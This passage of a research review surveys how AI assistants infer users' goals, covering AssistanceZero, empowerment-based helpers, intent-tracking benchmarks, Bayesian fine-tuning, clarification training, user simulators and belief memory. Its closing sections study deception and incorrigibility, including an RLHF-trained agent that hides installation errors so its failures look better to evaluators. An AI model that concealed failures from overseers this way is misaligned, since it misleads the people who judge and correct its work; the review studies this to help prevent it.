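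1. A recurrent network reads the history and makes four predictions: which action the assistant should take, how much reward will follow, which block belongs in each cell, and what the human will do next.
2. A tree search similar to POMCP, with these predictions in place of a simulator, picks the assistant's next action.
3. After each batch of games, the network learns to match the search's choices, the rewards received, the true plan and the human's real actions.

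The true plan is privileged information, but no teacher who knows it chooses the assistant's actions, so the assistant can still learn to act sensibly when it is unsure. The table shows how the methods performed with the same simulated human on houses not in the training set.

| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
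| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO with all changes | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

After training, AssistanceZero did as well without search as with it, so its advantage comes from what the network learned rather than from extra computation during play.

### Choosing the human model

The simulated human in that comparison imitated recorded players. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models, using 18 recorded games by five people, to find out which produces the best assistant. The table shows one or two models of each type. Prediction error is the cross-entropy between the model's predictions and the actions of people who played alone, and lower is better.

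| Human model | Prediction error | House completed after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking, trained with PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| Reward-seeking, trained with AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation of recorded players | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

The PPO model, which approximates the noisy-choice model, was the worst predictor of the eight and builds far faster than people. Pure imitation predicts single actions best, but small errors accumulate and it falls behind. The combined model predicts almost as well and builds at about the same pace as people. It also tended to produce the best assistants, so the researchers used it for their final tests.

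With this simulated human, AssistanceZero reduced human actions from 245 to 179 and built 26% of the house itself. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert reduced them only to 241 and built 3% of the house.

Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the assistants with real people. After a practice round, each participant built the same house alone, with each of the two assistants, and with an expert human helper, in random order. On a five-point scale, participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone.

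Participants were most impressed by how the agent learned from corrections. In one game, it built the walls too high. When the human broke one of the extra blocks, the agent removed the others.

This is the best evidence so far that an assistant can learn to help with a hidden goal in a large world. The comparison with imitation is less conclusive, because the imitating assistant was trained on simulated play and then on only nine games with the expert. A house plan is also an unusually precise goal, because every block is either right or wrong, which is rarely true of the parts of a written report.

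### Helping without inferring the goal

A rival approach avoids goal inference altogether. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, train assistants to increase a person's empowerment, which measures how much the person's actions can affect what happens. Formally, it is the largest possible mutual information between a sequence of actions and the state it leads to:

E(s) = max I(actions; final state | s)

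In a world without chance, a person's empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states they can reach in a given number of steps. Someone who is trapped and can reach only one state has an empowerment of 0 bits. If a robot clears a path so they can reach eight, their empowerment rises to 3 bits. Opening a second door to a room they can already reach doesn't increase their empowerment, because the number of states they can reach stays the same.

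Du and colleagues compared this with goal inference on a grid where four blocks surround a simulated person. A robot can move the blocks but doesn't know where the person wants to go. The average number of steps counts only successful trials.

| Robot's method | Success | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
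| Infers the goal from every space on the grid | 50% | 2.27 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference failed when the robot put a block on the space the person wanted to reach. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the robot no further evidence, so nothing changed. The empowerment method avoided this, but the person took almost twice as long to reach the goal as with a robot that had a short, correct list of goals.

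The researchers also tested the idea with 20 people who played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player must land a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot program that could not see the flags adjusted the player's controls. Players landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% of the time with one that also earned a reward for empowerment. The researchers approximated empowerment by how widely the craft's possible future positions varied. The second copilot kept the craft steadier and slower. But when the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode players who wanted to land and hovered instead, because landing ends the player's options.

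Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, give a theoretical reason why empowerment can work. If the person follows the noisy-choice model and the assistant looks far enough ahead, a version of empowerment is a lower bound on the square of the person's average reward. This average treats all possible reward functions as equally likely. Real people want some things much more often than others, and an assistant that ignores this gives up useful information. Puig and colleagues argue that help without any knowledge of the goal would often be counterproductive in a real home.

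A robot can also combine the two approaches. Du and colleagues point out that in their failed trials, a robot that switched to empowerment would have moved the block off the goal.

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied empowerment to a language model that suggests code as a programmer types. The model learns to write the predictable parts and stop where the programmer has a decision to make. To create training examples, the researchers take existing programs and find the longest continuation whose combined probability, according to a language model, stays above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.8 and the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.6, the example ends after the third piece, because the first three have a combined probability of 0.92 and all four have only 0.55.

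In a study with 18 programmers, 78% preferred this assistant to a version of the same model that lacked the training and was limited to short suggestions. The trained assistant made fewer suggestions (208 per person, against 333), and the programmers accepted a slightly larger share of them (8.1% against 6.2%). They also deleted about a quarter less of the text they had accepted.

The problems came from programming contests, and the model was small even for 2025. The study shows that an assistant can be more useful if it leaves decisions to the user. But Ellis and colleagues did not compare it with an assistant that infers what the user wants or asks them directly. They avoided questions because questions interrupt the programmer.

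## How well do language-model assistants track what a user wants?

A language-model assistant learns what a user wants mainly from what the user types. People rarely put everything into their first message. They add details, correct themselves and move on to related tasks, so the assistant has to keep revising its idea of the goal. In mid-2026, leading models still made many mistakes at this, even on problems they solved easily when given all the details at once.

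### The user's intent as a hidden state

Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, model a conversation as a POMDP whose hidden state is the user's intent. It has these parts:

- The state contains the task the user wants done, its details, a record of which details the user has revealed, and the right answer.
- The observation is the user's latest message together with the conversation so far.
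- The action is the assistant's reply, including any use of tools.
- The reward depends on whether the reply fits the right answer for the current intent.

Suppose a user asks for a restaurant in New York. If she then mentions that she is vegan, she reveals a detail of what she wanted all along. If she changes New York to Brooklyn, she revises a detail, and part of what the assistant remembers is now out of date. If she asks the assistant to book a table, she switches tasks, and the assistant has to carry over the location and her diet.

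An assistant that treated the user's goal as a fixed hidden parameter could handle the vegan detail but not the move to Brooklyn. It would weigh "New York" and "Brooklyn" as two pieces of evidence about the same goal, when it should drop "New York".

### Conversations that change course

To test this, researchers need conversations with known right answers, which are expensive to write. Tack and colleagues instead converted existing test problems, working backwards from the end:

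1. A language model splits a problem into a task and its details.
2. It invents wrong values for some of the details, and related tasks that the user might have asked about earlier.
3. A program arranges these into a conversation. The simulated user starts with an earlier task, gives some wrong values and later corrects them. By the last turn, the user wants exactly what the original problem asked for.
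4. The original problem's answer key or software tests grade the assistant's final reply.

In the main test, the user made six changes over at most seven turns, with two reveals, two revisions and two switches. For five of the nine models, the table shows the percentage of problems each solved, first with the whole problem in one message and then after the six changes.

| Model | School mathematics | Database queries | Web research | Software repairs |
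|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.0 → 82.0 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |

GPT-5.1 ran out of tool calls before it finished the software repairs, so its score of zero there does not mean that it misunderstood every user. The standard limit was 100 calls per turn, such as opening a file or running a test, and GPT-5.1 spent nearly all of its calls searching through the code. Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 also scored zero. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 got 200 calls per turn because they ran out more easily, so the software column is not a fair comparison between models.

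The software test also had only 50 problems, so GPT-5.5's fall from 86% to 80% is a difference of three problems. When the user only revised details, it solved two more problems than it did from a single message. The mathematics result is more reliable, because the test had 200 problems and GPT-5.5 got 37 more of them wrong.

### Which changes cause the errors

Most of the drop in mathematics scores came from users switching tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 87.5% when the user only switched tasks, compared with 96% when the user only revealed details over several turns and 97% when the user only revised them.

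Further changes lowered GPT-5.1's score, but a longer conversation alone did not. The model scored 87% on four-turn conversations that contained one change of each kind. When Tack and colleagues added three turns in which the user just repeated something, it scored 87.5%. When they used those three turns for further changes, it scored 82%.

When asked after each turn what the user currently wanted, GPT-5.1 was right 98% of the time with two reveals, 96% with two revisions and 82% with two switches. So the model sometimes failed to infer the current goal, not just to act on it.

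Acting on the goal was also a problem. On database queries with task switches, GPT-5.5 scored 65%. A reminder that stated the user's full current intent at every turn raised this to 75%, still short of the 80% it achieved from a single message. Earlier parts of the conversation apparently still misled the model even when it was given the right goal. The reminder also can't be used in practice, because it takes the intent straight from the simulator. Telling the model to list the relevant conditions before it answers is more realistic but helped less.

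Extra reasoning did not help GPT-5.1, which scored 82% on mathematics with reasoning on and 83% with it off. Reinforcement learning was more promising. Fewer than 50 training steps on converted mathematics problems raised the score of a small model, Qwen3-4B, from 64% to 76% without lowering its score on ordinary problems.

The absolute scores warrant caution for two reasons. All nine models scored between 73.5% and 83% on the mathematics conversations despite their quite different abilities, and GPT-5.5 did slightly worse than GPT-5.1, possibly because some of the converted problems are unclear. For instance, a detail from an earlier task may still seem to apply. Tack and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to screen for this, but it may have missed some cases. The study also appeared in July 2026, before GPT-6 Astra and other stronger models.

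### Inferring preferences from choices

A user's choices can also reveal what they want. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this with a simulated flight-booking service. In each of five rounds, the assistant sees three flights, described by departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It recommends one, then learns which the user wanted.

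Each simulated user has one of five fixed attitudes to each of the four flight features: a strong or weak preference for high values, a strong or weak preference for low values, or no preference. That gives 5⁴ = 625 combinations, or 624 without the user who has no preferences. The user always chooses the flight with the highest total value under these preferences.

A single choice usually reveals little about what a user wants. A user who picks a cheap, slow flight over an expensive, fast one that leaves earlier may want to save money, or may not mind the price but dislike early departures. The assistant has to keep both explanations open until a later choice distinguishes them, such as one between two flights that cost the same but leave at different times.

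With only 624 possible users, a program can calculate the exact belief. The Bayesian Assistant starts by treating all users as equally likely, updates their probabilities after every choice, and recommends the best flight under its current belief. After each round, Qiu and colleagues tested it on 100 new sets of flights. It was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five, compared with 33% for random guessing.

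Ordinary language models improved little over five rounds. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 45% to 51%, and GPT-4.1 Mini from 40% to 42%. The best of the eight, Llama 3 70B, went from 45% to 58%, which only matched the Bayesian Assistant's score after one round. Asking models to reason step by step did not help much, and neither did using 30 rounds instead of five. People who played the assistant went from 39% to 47%.

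Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three small models, training them further on selected examples. One version of each model learned to imitate the Bayesian Assistant, including its early mistakes. Another learned from an "oracle" that always recommended the flight the user wanted. The table shows accuracy after the first and fifth rounds.

| Model | Before training | Trained on the oracle | Trained on the Bayesian Assistant |
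|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% → 37% | 50% → 61% | 57% → 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% → 38% | 48% → 62% | 57% → 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% → 37% | 43% → 53% | 55% → 68% |

The Bayesian Assistant is a better teacher than the oracle, even though it makes mistakes and the oracle is always right. This is probably because the oracle uses information that the model does not have, just as the new employee's all-knowing colleague used information that she lacked. The Bayesian Assistant bases its guesses on the same evidence the model has, so they show the model what to conclude from it.

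The skill carried over to other tasks. Training on flights alone raised Gemma's accuracy at recommending hotels after five rounds from 37% to 66%. In a shopping task with real product descriptions, where it is hard to list every possible preference, accuracy rose from 54% to 73%. Training directly on shopping worked even better.

Qiu and colleagues also recruited 500 people to act as users. Models without the fine-tuning did well from the start, because many people want similar things. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* explains that such models often respond as if everyone wants the cheapest option. Only the fine-tuned models improved as they were given more of a person's choices.

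Every method was less accurate with people than with simulated users, because people's choices often contradicted the preferences they had stated. With people, even the Bayesian Assistant was less accurate than the fine-tuned models, because its overly rational model of users assumes that they choose consistently.

### Do the trained models hold beliefs?

A model could imitate the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations without representing anything like its beliefs. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) looks inside the models that Qiu and colleagues had trained, focusing on Gemma.

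The model trained on the Bayesian Assistant agreed with its recommendation 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on the oracle. The first model's errors were also more sensible, since it tended to pick the Bayesian Assistant's second choice and rarely its last.

Next they trained simple programs, called probes, to read the user's preferences from the models' internal activity. The probes worked on both fine-tuned models from the middle layers onwards, and were more accurate on the one trained on the Bayesian Assistant. They did not work on the original model.

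A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Tsvilodub and colleagues also intervened on the model's internal activity. They averaged the activity that went with a strong preference, such as for low prices, and blended this pattern into the model as it processed a different conversation. If the model's recommendation depends on its belief about the user, it should change whenever the new belief favours another flight, and otherwise stay the same. The model trained on the Bayesian Assistant responded correctly 77% of the time, while the one trained on the oracle did so 52% of the time, which is close to chance. Blending in random patterns had almost no effect.

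The intervention worked only when it covered several layers and a stretch of text. The belief therefore seems to be spread across the network, unlike the single list of probabilities that the Bayesian Assistant keeps.

In a final test, an exact program calculated the best recommendation from the beliefs that the probes had read. For the model trained on the Bayesian Assistant, this raised agreement only from 84% to 86%, so the model already used its beliefs well, and its remaining errors came mostly from inaccurate beliefs. For the model trained on the oracle, agreement rose from 69% to 78%, so that model held useful information that it did not use in its recommendations. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that the better model is as Bayesian as its beliefs allow, but not a genuine Bayesian decision maker.

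The experiments used small models from 2024 and preferences that never changed. They show that training can give a language model a usable belief about a user, but not whether current large models form such beliefs without that training.

### Training a model to ask

The flight assistant can only watch, but most assistants can also ask questions. Language models do not reliably ask when the benefit of the answer would outweigh the burden of asking. They tend to answer an ambiguous request as if it had one meaning, or to ask questions that are too vague to help.

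Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, give an example from a set of questions about company accounts. A user asked for the operating loss carryforward, but the table had one figure for 2018 and another for 2019. One model asked for "more context", learned nothing new and gave a wrong total. It would have been better to ask which year the user meant.

Their method, CIGAsk, treats the user's true question as the hidden state. At each step the model can think, ask or answer. A simulated user, played by GPT-4o, knows the true question and replies. The model learns by reinforcement learning from a reward with three parts:

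- The first part measures how well the final answer matches the right one, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- The second rewards informative questions. A separate copy of the model, which does not change during training, estimates the probability of the right answer with and without the user's reply. The reward is 0.3 times the difference between the logarithms of these probabilities, within fixed limits.
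- The third rewards asking at the right time. The model gains 0.3 if it asks about an ambiguous request. It loses 0.3 if it answers an ambiguous request without asking, or asks about a clear one.

If a reply raises the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.6, the question scores 0.3 × ln 3, or about 0.33. A reply that only repeats the original request barely changes the probability, so the question scores close to zero.

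The table compares versions of a model with 7 billion parameters on the company accounts.

| Method | Answer score | Asks if the request is ambiguous | Asks if the request is clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers at once | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Always asks first | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Chooses, without training | 0.481 | 33% | 41% |
| Imitates example conversations | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| CIGAsk without the reward for timing | 0.736 | 17% | 4% |
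| CIGAsk without the reward for information | 0.744 | 76% | 17% |
| CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |

Asking every time gave the worst answers. The questions followed a fixed template and added confusion when the request was already clear. The untrained model that could choose whether to ask also chose poorly, asking about clear requests more often than ambiguous ones.

CIGAsk still asks many needless questions. Only about 16% of the requests in this data set are ambiguous. Out of 1,000 requests, the model would ask for clarification on about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones, so three in five of its questions would be unnecessary. The same method did much better with a different starting model, Gemma 2 9B, which asked for clarification on about 81% of ambiguous requests and only 3% of clear ones. By the same calculation, about one in six of its questions would be unnecessary.

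Li and colleagues chose the penalty for a needless question, and of the three values they tried, 0.3 gave the best answers. But the right penalty depends on the user and the stakes. For example, an agent about to send a report to every client should accept more needless questions than one looking up a figure. CIGAsk also needs training examples that people have labelled as clear or ambiguous.

### Questions before a long task

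A wrong guess about what the user wants wastes more work when the assistant works alone for a long time. Deep research agents may search the web for half an hour before they deliver a report. In *IntentRL*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to question the user before the research starts. Another model then combines the answers into a more precise request for the research agent.

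The study started with 50 research tasks that had detailed marking criteria. The researchers removed details from each request to make it vague, and treated both the missing details and the preferences implied by the criteria as the user's hidden intent. They used these intents to build a graph of questions, some of which make sense only after the user has answered others. Different paths through the graph produced 371 sequences of intents and 2,347 question-and-answer turns.

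Training had two stages. In the first, a model learned to ask questions close in meaning to the next useful ones in these dialogues. That model then held practice conversations with a simulated user, and the researchers trained a new model on both those conversations and the original dialogues.

The reward penalizes repetition. A single question whose similarity to a hidden intent is 0.7 scores 2.4, which is 2 × 0.7 plus 1 for asking only one question. The first repeated question lowers the reward by a net 3 points, and the second by 7. Without such penalties, the share of questions that matched a real intent fell from 36% to 13%.

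At its best setting, IntentRL asked nine questions, of which about 36% matched something the user wanted. Together they uncovered 27% of the hidden intents. (Luo and colleagues swap the definitions of these two measures at one point, but this reading fits how the figures change with more questions.) The questions built into OpenAI's research agent scored 11% and 7% on the same measures. With twelve questions, IntentRL uncovered little more and the reports got slightly worse.

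Better questions led to better reports. On a benchmark of research tasks, OpenAI's agent scored 36.6 when it asked no questions, 40.3 with its own questions and 44.9 with IntentRL's. On another benchmark, where many tasks depended on very recent events, the gains were smaller and a rival method sometimes did better than IntentRL. Poor questions can do harm. When researchers tested Qwen's agent on requests from people with known profiles, its own questions lowered its personalisation score from 5.7 to 4.6.

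IntentRL learns what to ask but not whether to ask, since it always asks a fixed number of questions. Roughly six of the nine miss, which a busy user might not tolerate. The comparison with OpenAI's questions also gives IntentRL an advantage, because it was trained with the same kind of simulated user that was used to test it.

Neither study measured how often assistants in everyday use ask for clarification, or whether users mind being asked. CIGAsk asked for clarification on 6% to 9% of general-knowledge questions outside its training data, but these were test questions rather than tasks from users.

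### Practising on simulated users

Training an assistant with reinforcement learning takes thousands of conversations, so most of this training uses simulated users. The user determines what happens next in a conversation, so unrealistic simulated users make the training environment unrealistic.

The quality of the simulator matters even for simple questions. CIGAsk's score barely changed when Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a 7-billion-parameter model as the simulator. With a 3-billion-parameter simulator, the score fell from 0.795 to 0.677, and the assistant asked about only 46% of ambiguous requests. The smallest simulator's reply fitted the user's true intent in only one of the eight conversations the researchers checked by hand, and an assistant has little reason to ask questions if the answers are wrong.

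A simulator that answers correctly may still not behave like a person. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of simulator by training copies of one small assistant with different simulators and keeping everything else the same. A role-playing simulator is an ordinary language model told to act as a user. A fine-tuned simulator has been trained on messages that real people sent to chatbots.

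They then asked 283 people to work on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side and choose the better reply at each turn. The assistant trained with a role-playing simulator won 51% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, so the training made no measurable difference. The assistant trained with a fine-tuned simulator won 58% of comparisons with the untrained assistant and 57% with the one trained with the role-playing simulator.

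The next table shows the percentage of comparisons that each trained assistant won against the untrained one on WildBench, a benchmark that uses real user requests and AI judges.

| Simulated user in training | Size (billions of parameters) | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing, basic instructions | 14 | 55.4% |
| Role-playing, with personality descriptions | 14 | 61.3% |
| The same, with a newer model | 14 | 60.0% |
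| The same, with a newer model | 32 | 63.3% |
| Fine-tuned on real users | 7 | 67.9% |
| Fine-tuned on real users | 14 | 68.4% |
| Fine-tuned on real users | 32 | 75.0% |

Personality descriptions made role-playing simulators more useful, but using newer and larger models for the role-playing gave no significant further gain. Assistants improved with a larger fine-tuned simulator, though only the step to 32 billion parameters made a clear difference. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger role-playing model writes more fluently without behaving more like a person. A larger fine-tuned model predicts real users' messages better.

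Role-playing simulators tend to act as cooperative, orderly and predictable users, whereas real people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. An assistant trained only with cooperative users has no practice with other behavior, just as a robot trained on a single floor has no practice on other surfaces. Suh and colleagues tested an assistant trained with a role-playing simulator and another trained with a fine-tuned simulator. With the role-playing simulator as the user, the first assistant scored 88.5 out of 100, almost the same as the second. With the fine-tuned simulator as the user, the first scored 72.9 and the second 82.5.

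This calls for caution about CIGAsk and IntentRL, because both trained and tested their assistants with language models that played helpful users. The scripted users in the evolving-intent study are also tidier than real ones. The flight experiments provide stronger evidence because they included real people, though the results with those people were less impressive than in simulation.

The simulator study tested only assistants with 3 billion parameters or fewer. Its human test covered only writing, and the researchers did not test the effect of simulator size with people. They found no significant difference between the two kinds of training on mathematics and coding, where success depends less on understanding the user.

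### Remembering a user without settling too early

Each of these conversations takes place in one sitting. An assistant that works with someone for months depends on its harness to store notes and retrieve the relevant ones. Most such systems store each note as a settled fact. If a user asks for one short report, the note may read "prefers short reports", even if the user was just in a hurry. The assistant then writes only short reports, and the user does not bother to complain, so the assistant gets no evidence that the note is wrong.

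Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, call this self-reinforcing error. Their system, BeliefMem, stores several possible conclusions about the same thing, each with a number between 0 and 1 for how well the evidence supports it. When the assistant looks up a topic, it retrieves the competing conclusions and their numbers.

New evidence for a conclusion raises its number p to

p′ = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ)

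where Δ is the strength of the new evidence, as a language model judges it. The number can never exceed 0.99. Suppose "prefers short reports" starts at 0.7 and the boss asks for another short report, with a strength of 0.7. The number rises to 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91. If he then asks for a thorough report, the system adds "prefers thorough reports" at 0.7 or more, cuts "prefers short reports" to 0.25, and keeps the old value in its records.

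Liao and colleagues point out that these numbers are not calibrated probabilities. In the example, if each request were a hint that is right 80% of the time, an exact belief would still give "short" a probability of 0.8 after two requests for short reports and one for a thorough report. BeliefMem instead favours "thorough" after a single contrary request. That is useful if the boss has changed his mind but a mistake if he has made an exception. Both conclusions remain visible, so the assistant can still ask him which he prefers.

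BeliefMem scored 42.4 out of 100 with GPT-4o mini on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations of up to 35 sessions. The best rival's published result was 41.0. BeliefMem's advantage was larger in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, where it completed 59%, compared with 54% for the best rival and 22% for an agent without memory. When the researchers planted false notes, BeliefMem corrected them nearly twice as often as a version that stored settled facts.

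It is less clear how much of this comes from storing uncertainty. When BeliefMem stored only settled facts, its LoCoMo score fell to 22.6, far below rival systems that do the same, so this version was probably a weak baseline. Neither benchmark tests whether an assistant can infer a preference the user never stated. LoCoMo's questions are mostly about what people said, and in ALFWorld the agent knows its goal from the start.

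## What goes wrong when a goal is inferred instead of given?

A designer may write down the wrong reward function. An agent that infers its goal from people avoids this mistake, but it can misinterpret what they do. People may also judge the agent's work without seeing all of it. Researchers have therefore asked whether an agent that is uncertain about the goal will let people correct it.

### One behaviour, many goals

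Suppose a boss asks for a short report in every situation a new employee could observe. He may want short reports, he may want thorough ones but always ask for the wrong thing, or he may have no preference and ask for short ones out of habit. All three explanations predict the same requests, so further observation can't show the employee which is true.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that behaviour alone cannot rule out any goal. The paper describes a person by a pair (p, R), where R is the person's reward function and p is a planner, a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An agent that knows only the policy π has to find a pair for which p(R) = π. For any policy and any reward function, at least one planner fits, because a planner can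 produce π whatever the reward is.

If the person always acts optimally, as Ng and Russell assumed, an agent can narrow down the reward by watching the person in enough different environments. More observation doesn't help in Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, because they already assume that the agent knows what the person would do in every state.

A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. By this measure, some absurd explanations are always among the simplest:

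- The person wants nothing and just follows π.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for each action that π recommends, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets a reward of −1 for each action that π recommends and 0 for any other, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each of these takes only a few extra lines of code once π is written down. Any other explanation also has to contain enough information to reproduce π, so it can't be much shorter. A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify the size of each bias, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts the price someone will pay for chocolate or wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last point but do not prove it. Their results also assume a programming language in which a few basic operations are short.

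An agent can't distinguish a person's goal from its opposite by simplicity alone. If a planner p and a reward function R fit the person's behaviour, so does a pair in which the person wants the reverse of R and always does what they want least. The program for the second pair is only slightly longer. An agent that chose that pair would work against the person at every step.

To identify the goal, the agent needs assumptions about what people want or how they make mistakes, which it cannot learn from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. One example is the noisy-choice model, which rules out a boss who always asks for the wrong thing. But it treats mistakes as random, and many human mistakes are systematic.

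Another option is to learn the planner from tasks in which the person's goal is known. If the employee knows that her boss wanted the cheapest hotel on three trips, and he booked it each time, she has evidence that he doesn't always choose what he wants least. But she still has to assume that he chooses reports the way he chooses hotels. If she asks him what he wants, she has to assume that his answer matches his goal, because answering is also behaviour and he might always ask for the wrong thing.

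People infer one another's goals every day and often agree, so they must share assumptions of this kind. Assistants such as AssistanceZero also work because their designers built in or trained a model of human behavior, and the practical danger is that this model is wrong.

### Certain of the wrong goal

Suppose the boss picks whichever of two drafts has the clearer summary, regardless of length, and 70% of the time this happens to be the short one. The employee considers only two goals, "wants short reports" and "wants thorough reports", and assumes he picks the length he wants 88% of the time.

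Each time a person picks a short draft, an observer inferring his goal multiplies the odds that he wants short reports by 7.4, and each time he picks a long one, she divides them by 7.4. If she starts at even odds, then after seven short choices and three long ones her odds are about 3,000 to 1. She is almost certain of a goal he does not have, and more data will usually make her more certain.

She could estimate his reliability instead of assuming it. If she correctly put it at 70%, her odds after the same ten choices would be only 30 to 1, but they would still favour the wrong theory and keep growing with more choices. She would do better to check how well her favoured theory predicts his choices. With 88% reliability, the theory predicts 88 short drafts in 100, but she would see about 70, a gap too large to be chance. After only ten choices, however, she would have little reason to doubt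 the theory, since seven or fewer short drafts would occur about 11% of the time even if it were right.

Lazarski and Fisac mention a related safeguard, in which a robot loses confidence and does nothing when it sees an action that none of its candidate goals can explain. This wouldn't help the employee much, because neither of the boss's possible choices is very surprising on its own.

In his thesis, Hadfield-Menell shows that a robot may keep taking suboptimal actions indefinitely if its model of a person's preferences leaves out something the person cares about. The loss can be arbitrarily large when what was left out competes for resources with what the robot optimises. For example, an employee who thinks only speed and brevity matter may spend less time checking facts. His theoretical remedies are to keep revising the agent's incentives as it works and to limit its side effects.

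The harm from listing the wrong candidate goals depends on the situation. In the grid experiment by Du and colleagues, a list of two wrong goals cut success by almost half when the person started in the centre, but only from 100% to 92% when they started in a corner. Listing every space guaranteed that the right goal was included, but success from the corner was still only 90%.

An agent could also test its model before relying on it. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) discusses a proposal by Milli and colleagues in which a robot obeys orders for a trial period, then acts on its own judgement only if its model predicted the orders well. Carey objects that the test uses the same software that may be faulty. If the robot's program treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, its predictions will look perfect, and it may then take the bad one every time.

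### Feedback from people who see only part of the work

In these examples the person has information that the agent lacks, but the reverse is often true. For example, a language model that has worked with files and web pages for an hour has a record of everything it did, while its user may see only a summary.

Developers train many assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human evaluators compare pairs of outputs, a program learns a reward function that predicts their choices, and the assistant learns to earn that reward. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when the evaluators see only part of what the assistant did.

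In their model, the evaluator sees observations o and forms a belief B(s | o) about the sequence of events s behind them. The evaluator then follows the noisy-choice model, using the expected return under this belief. If observations are deterministic, standard RLHF ends up rewarding

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) G(s′)

where G is the true return, o is what the evaluator sees when s happens, and the sum runs over every sequence s′ that the evaluator considers possible. The agent therefore learns to make its work look good to the evaluator, which may differ from doing good work.

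In the simplest example, an agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, software that lets other programs use the graphics card. Installing the driver earns a reward of 1, successfully installing CUDA adds 10, and failing to install it subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, but then a failure subtracts 6, because people dislike hidden failures. The evaluator sees only a log, so if the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried to install it.

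Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, and the evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a silent log means the installation failed. A silent log then looks worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 6) = −2, while a visible error message looks worth 1 − 5 = −4, so the agent can make a failure look better by hiding the error message. The table shows this case and another in which success is rarer and the evaluator is more suspicious.

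| After installing the driver, the agent | True value (50% success, 50% suspicion) | Apparent value | True value (10% success, 90% suspicion) | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, RLHF teaches the agent to hide errors, even though showing them is better. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The evaluator overestimates the agent's policy more than the best policy, so the agent's policy looks better.

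A more suspicious evaluator would prevent this. With these rewards, showing errors looks better once the evaluator thinks a silent log is more than 83% likely to hide a failure. But suspicion creates a different problem in the second case, where the agent should stop after installing the driver because CUDA will probably fail. A silent log now looks so bad that the agent tries to install it anyway, to prove that it has nothing to hide. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, which means giving up real value so that the evaluator does not underestimate the agent. An employee does the same if she spends a whole meeting proving that she worked hard last week and leaves no time to plan the next week.

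Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these problems must occur whenever observations are deterministic and RLHF with unlimited feedback ranks a worse policy above the best one. In simulations of the CUDA example, the trained agent switched from hiding errors to showing them at exactly the level of suspicion the researchers had calculated.

### Modelling what the evaluator believes

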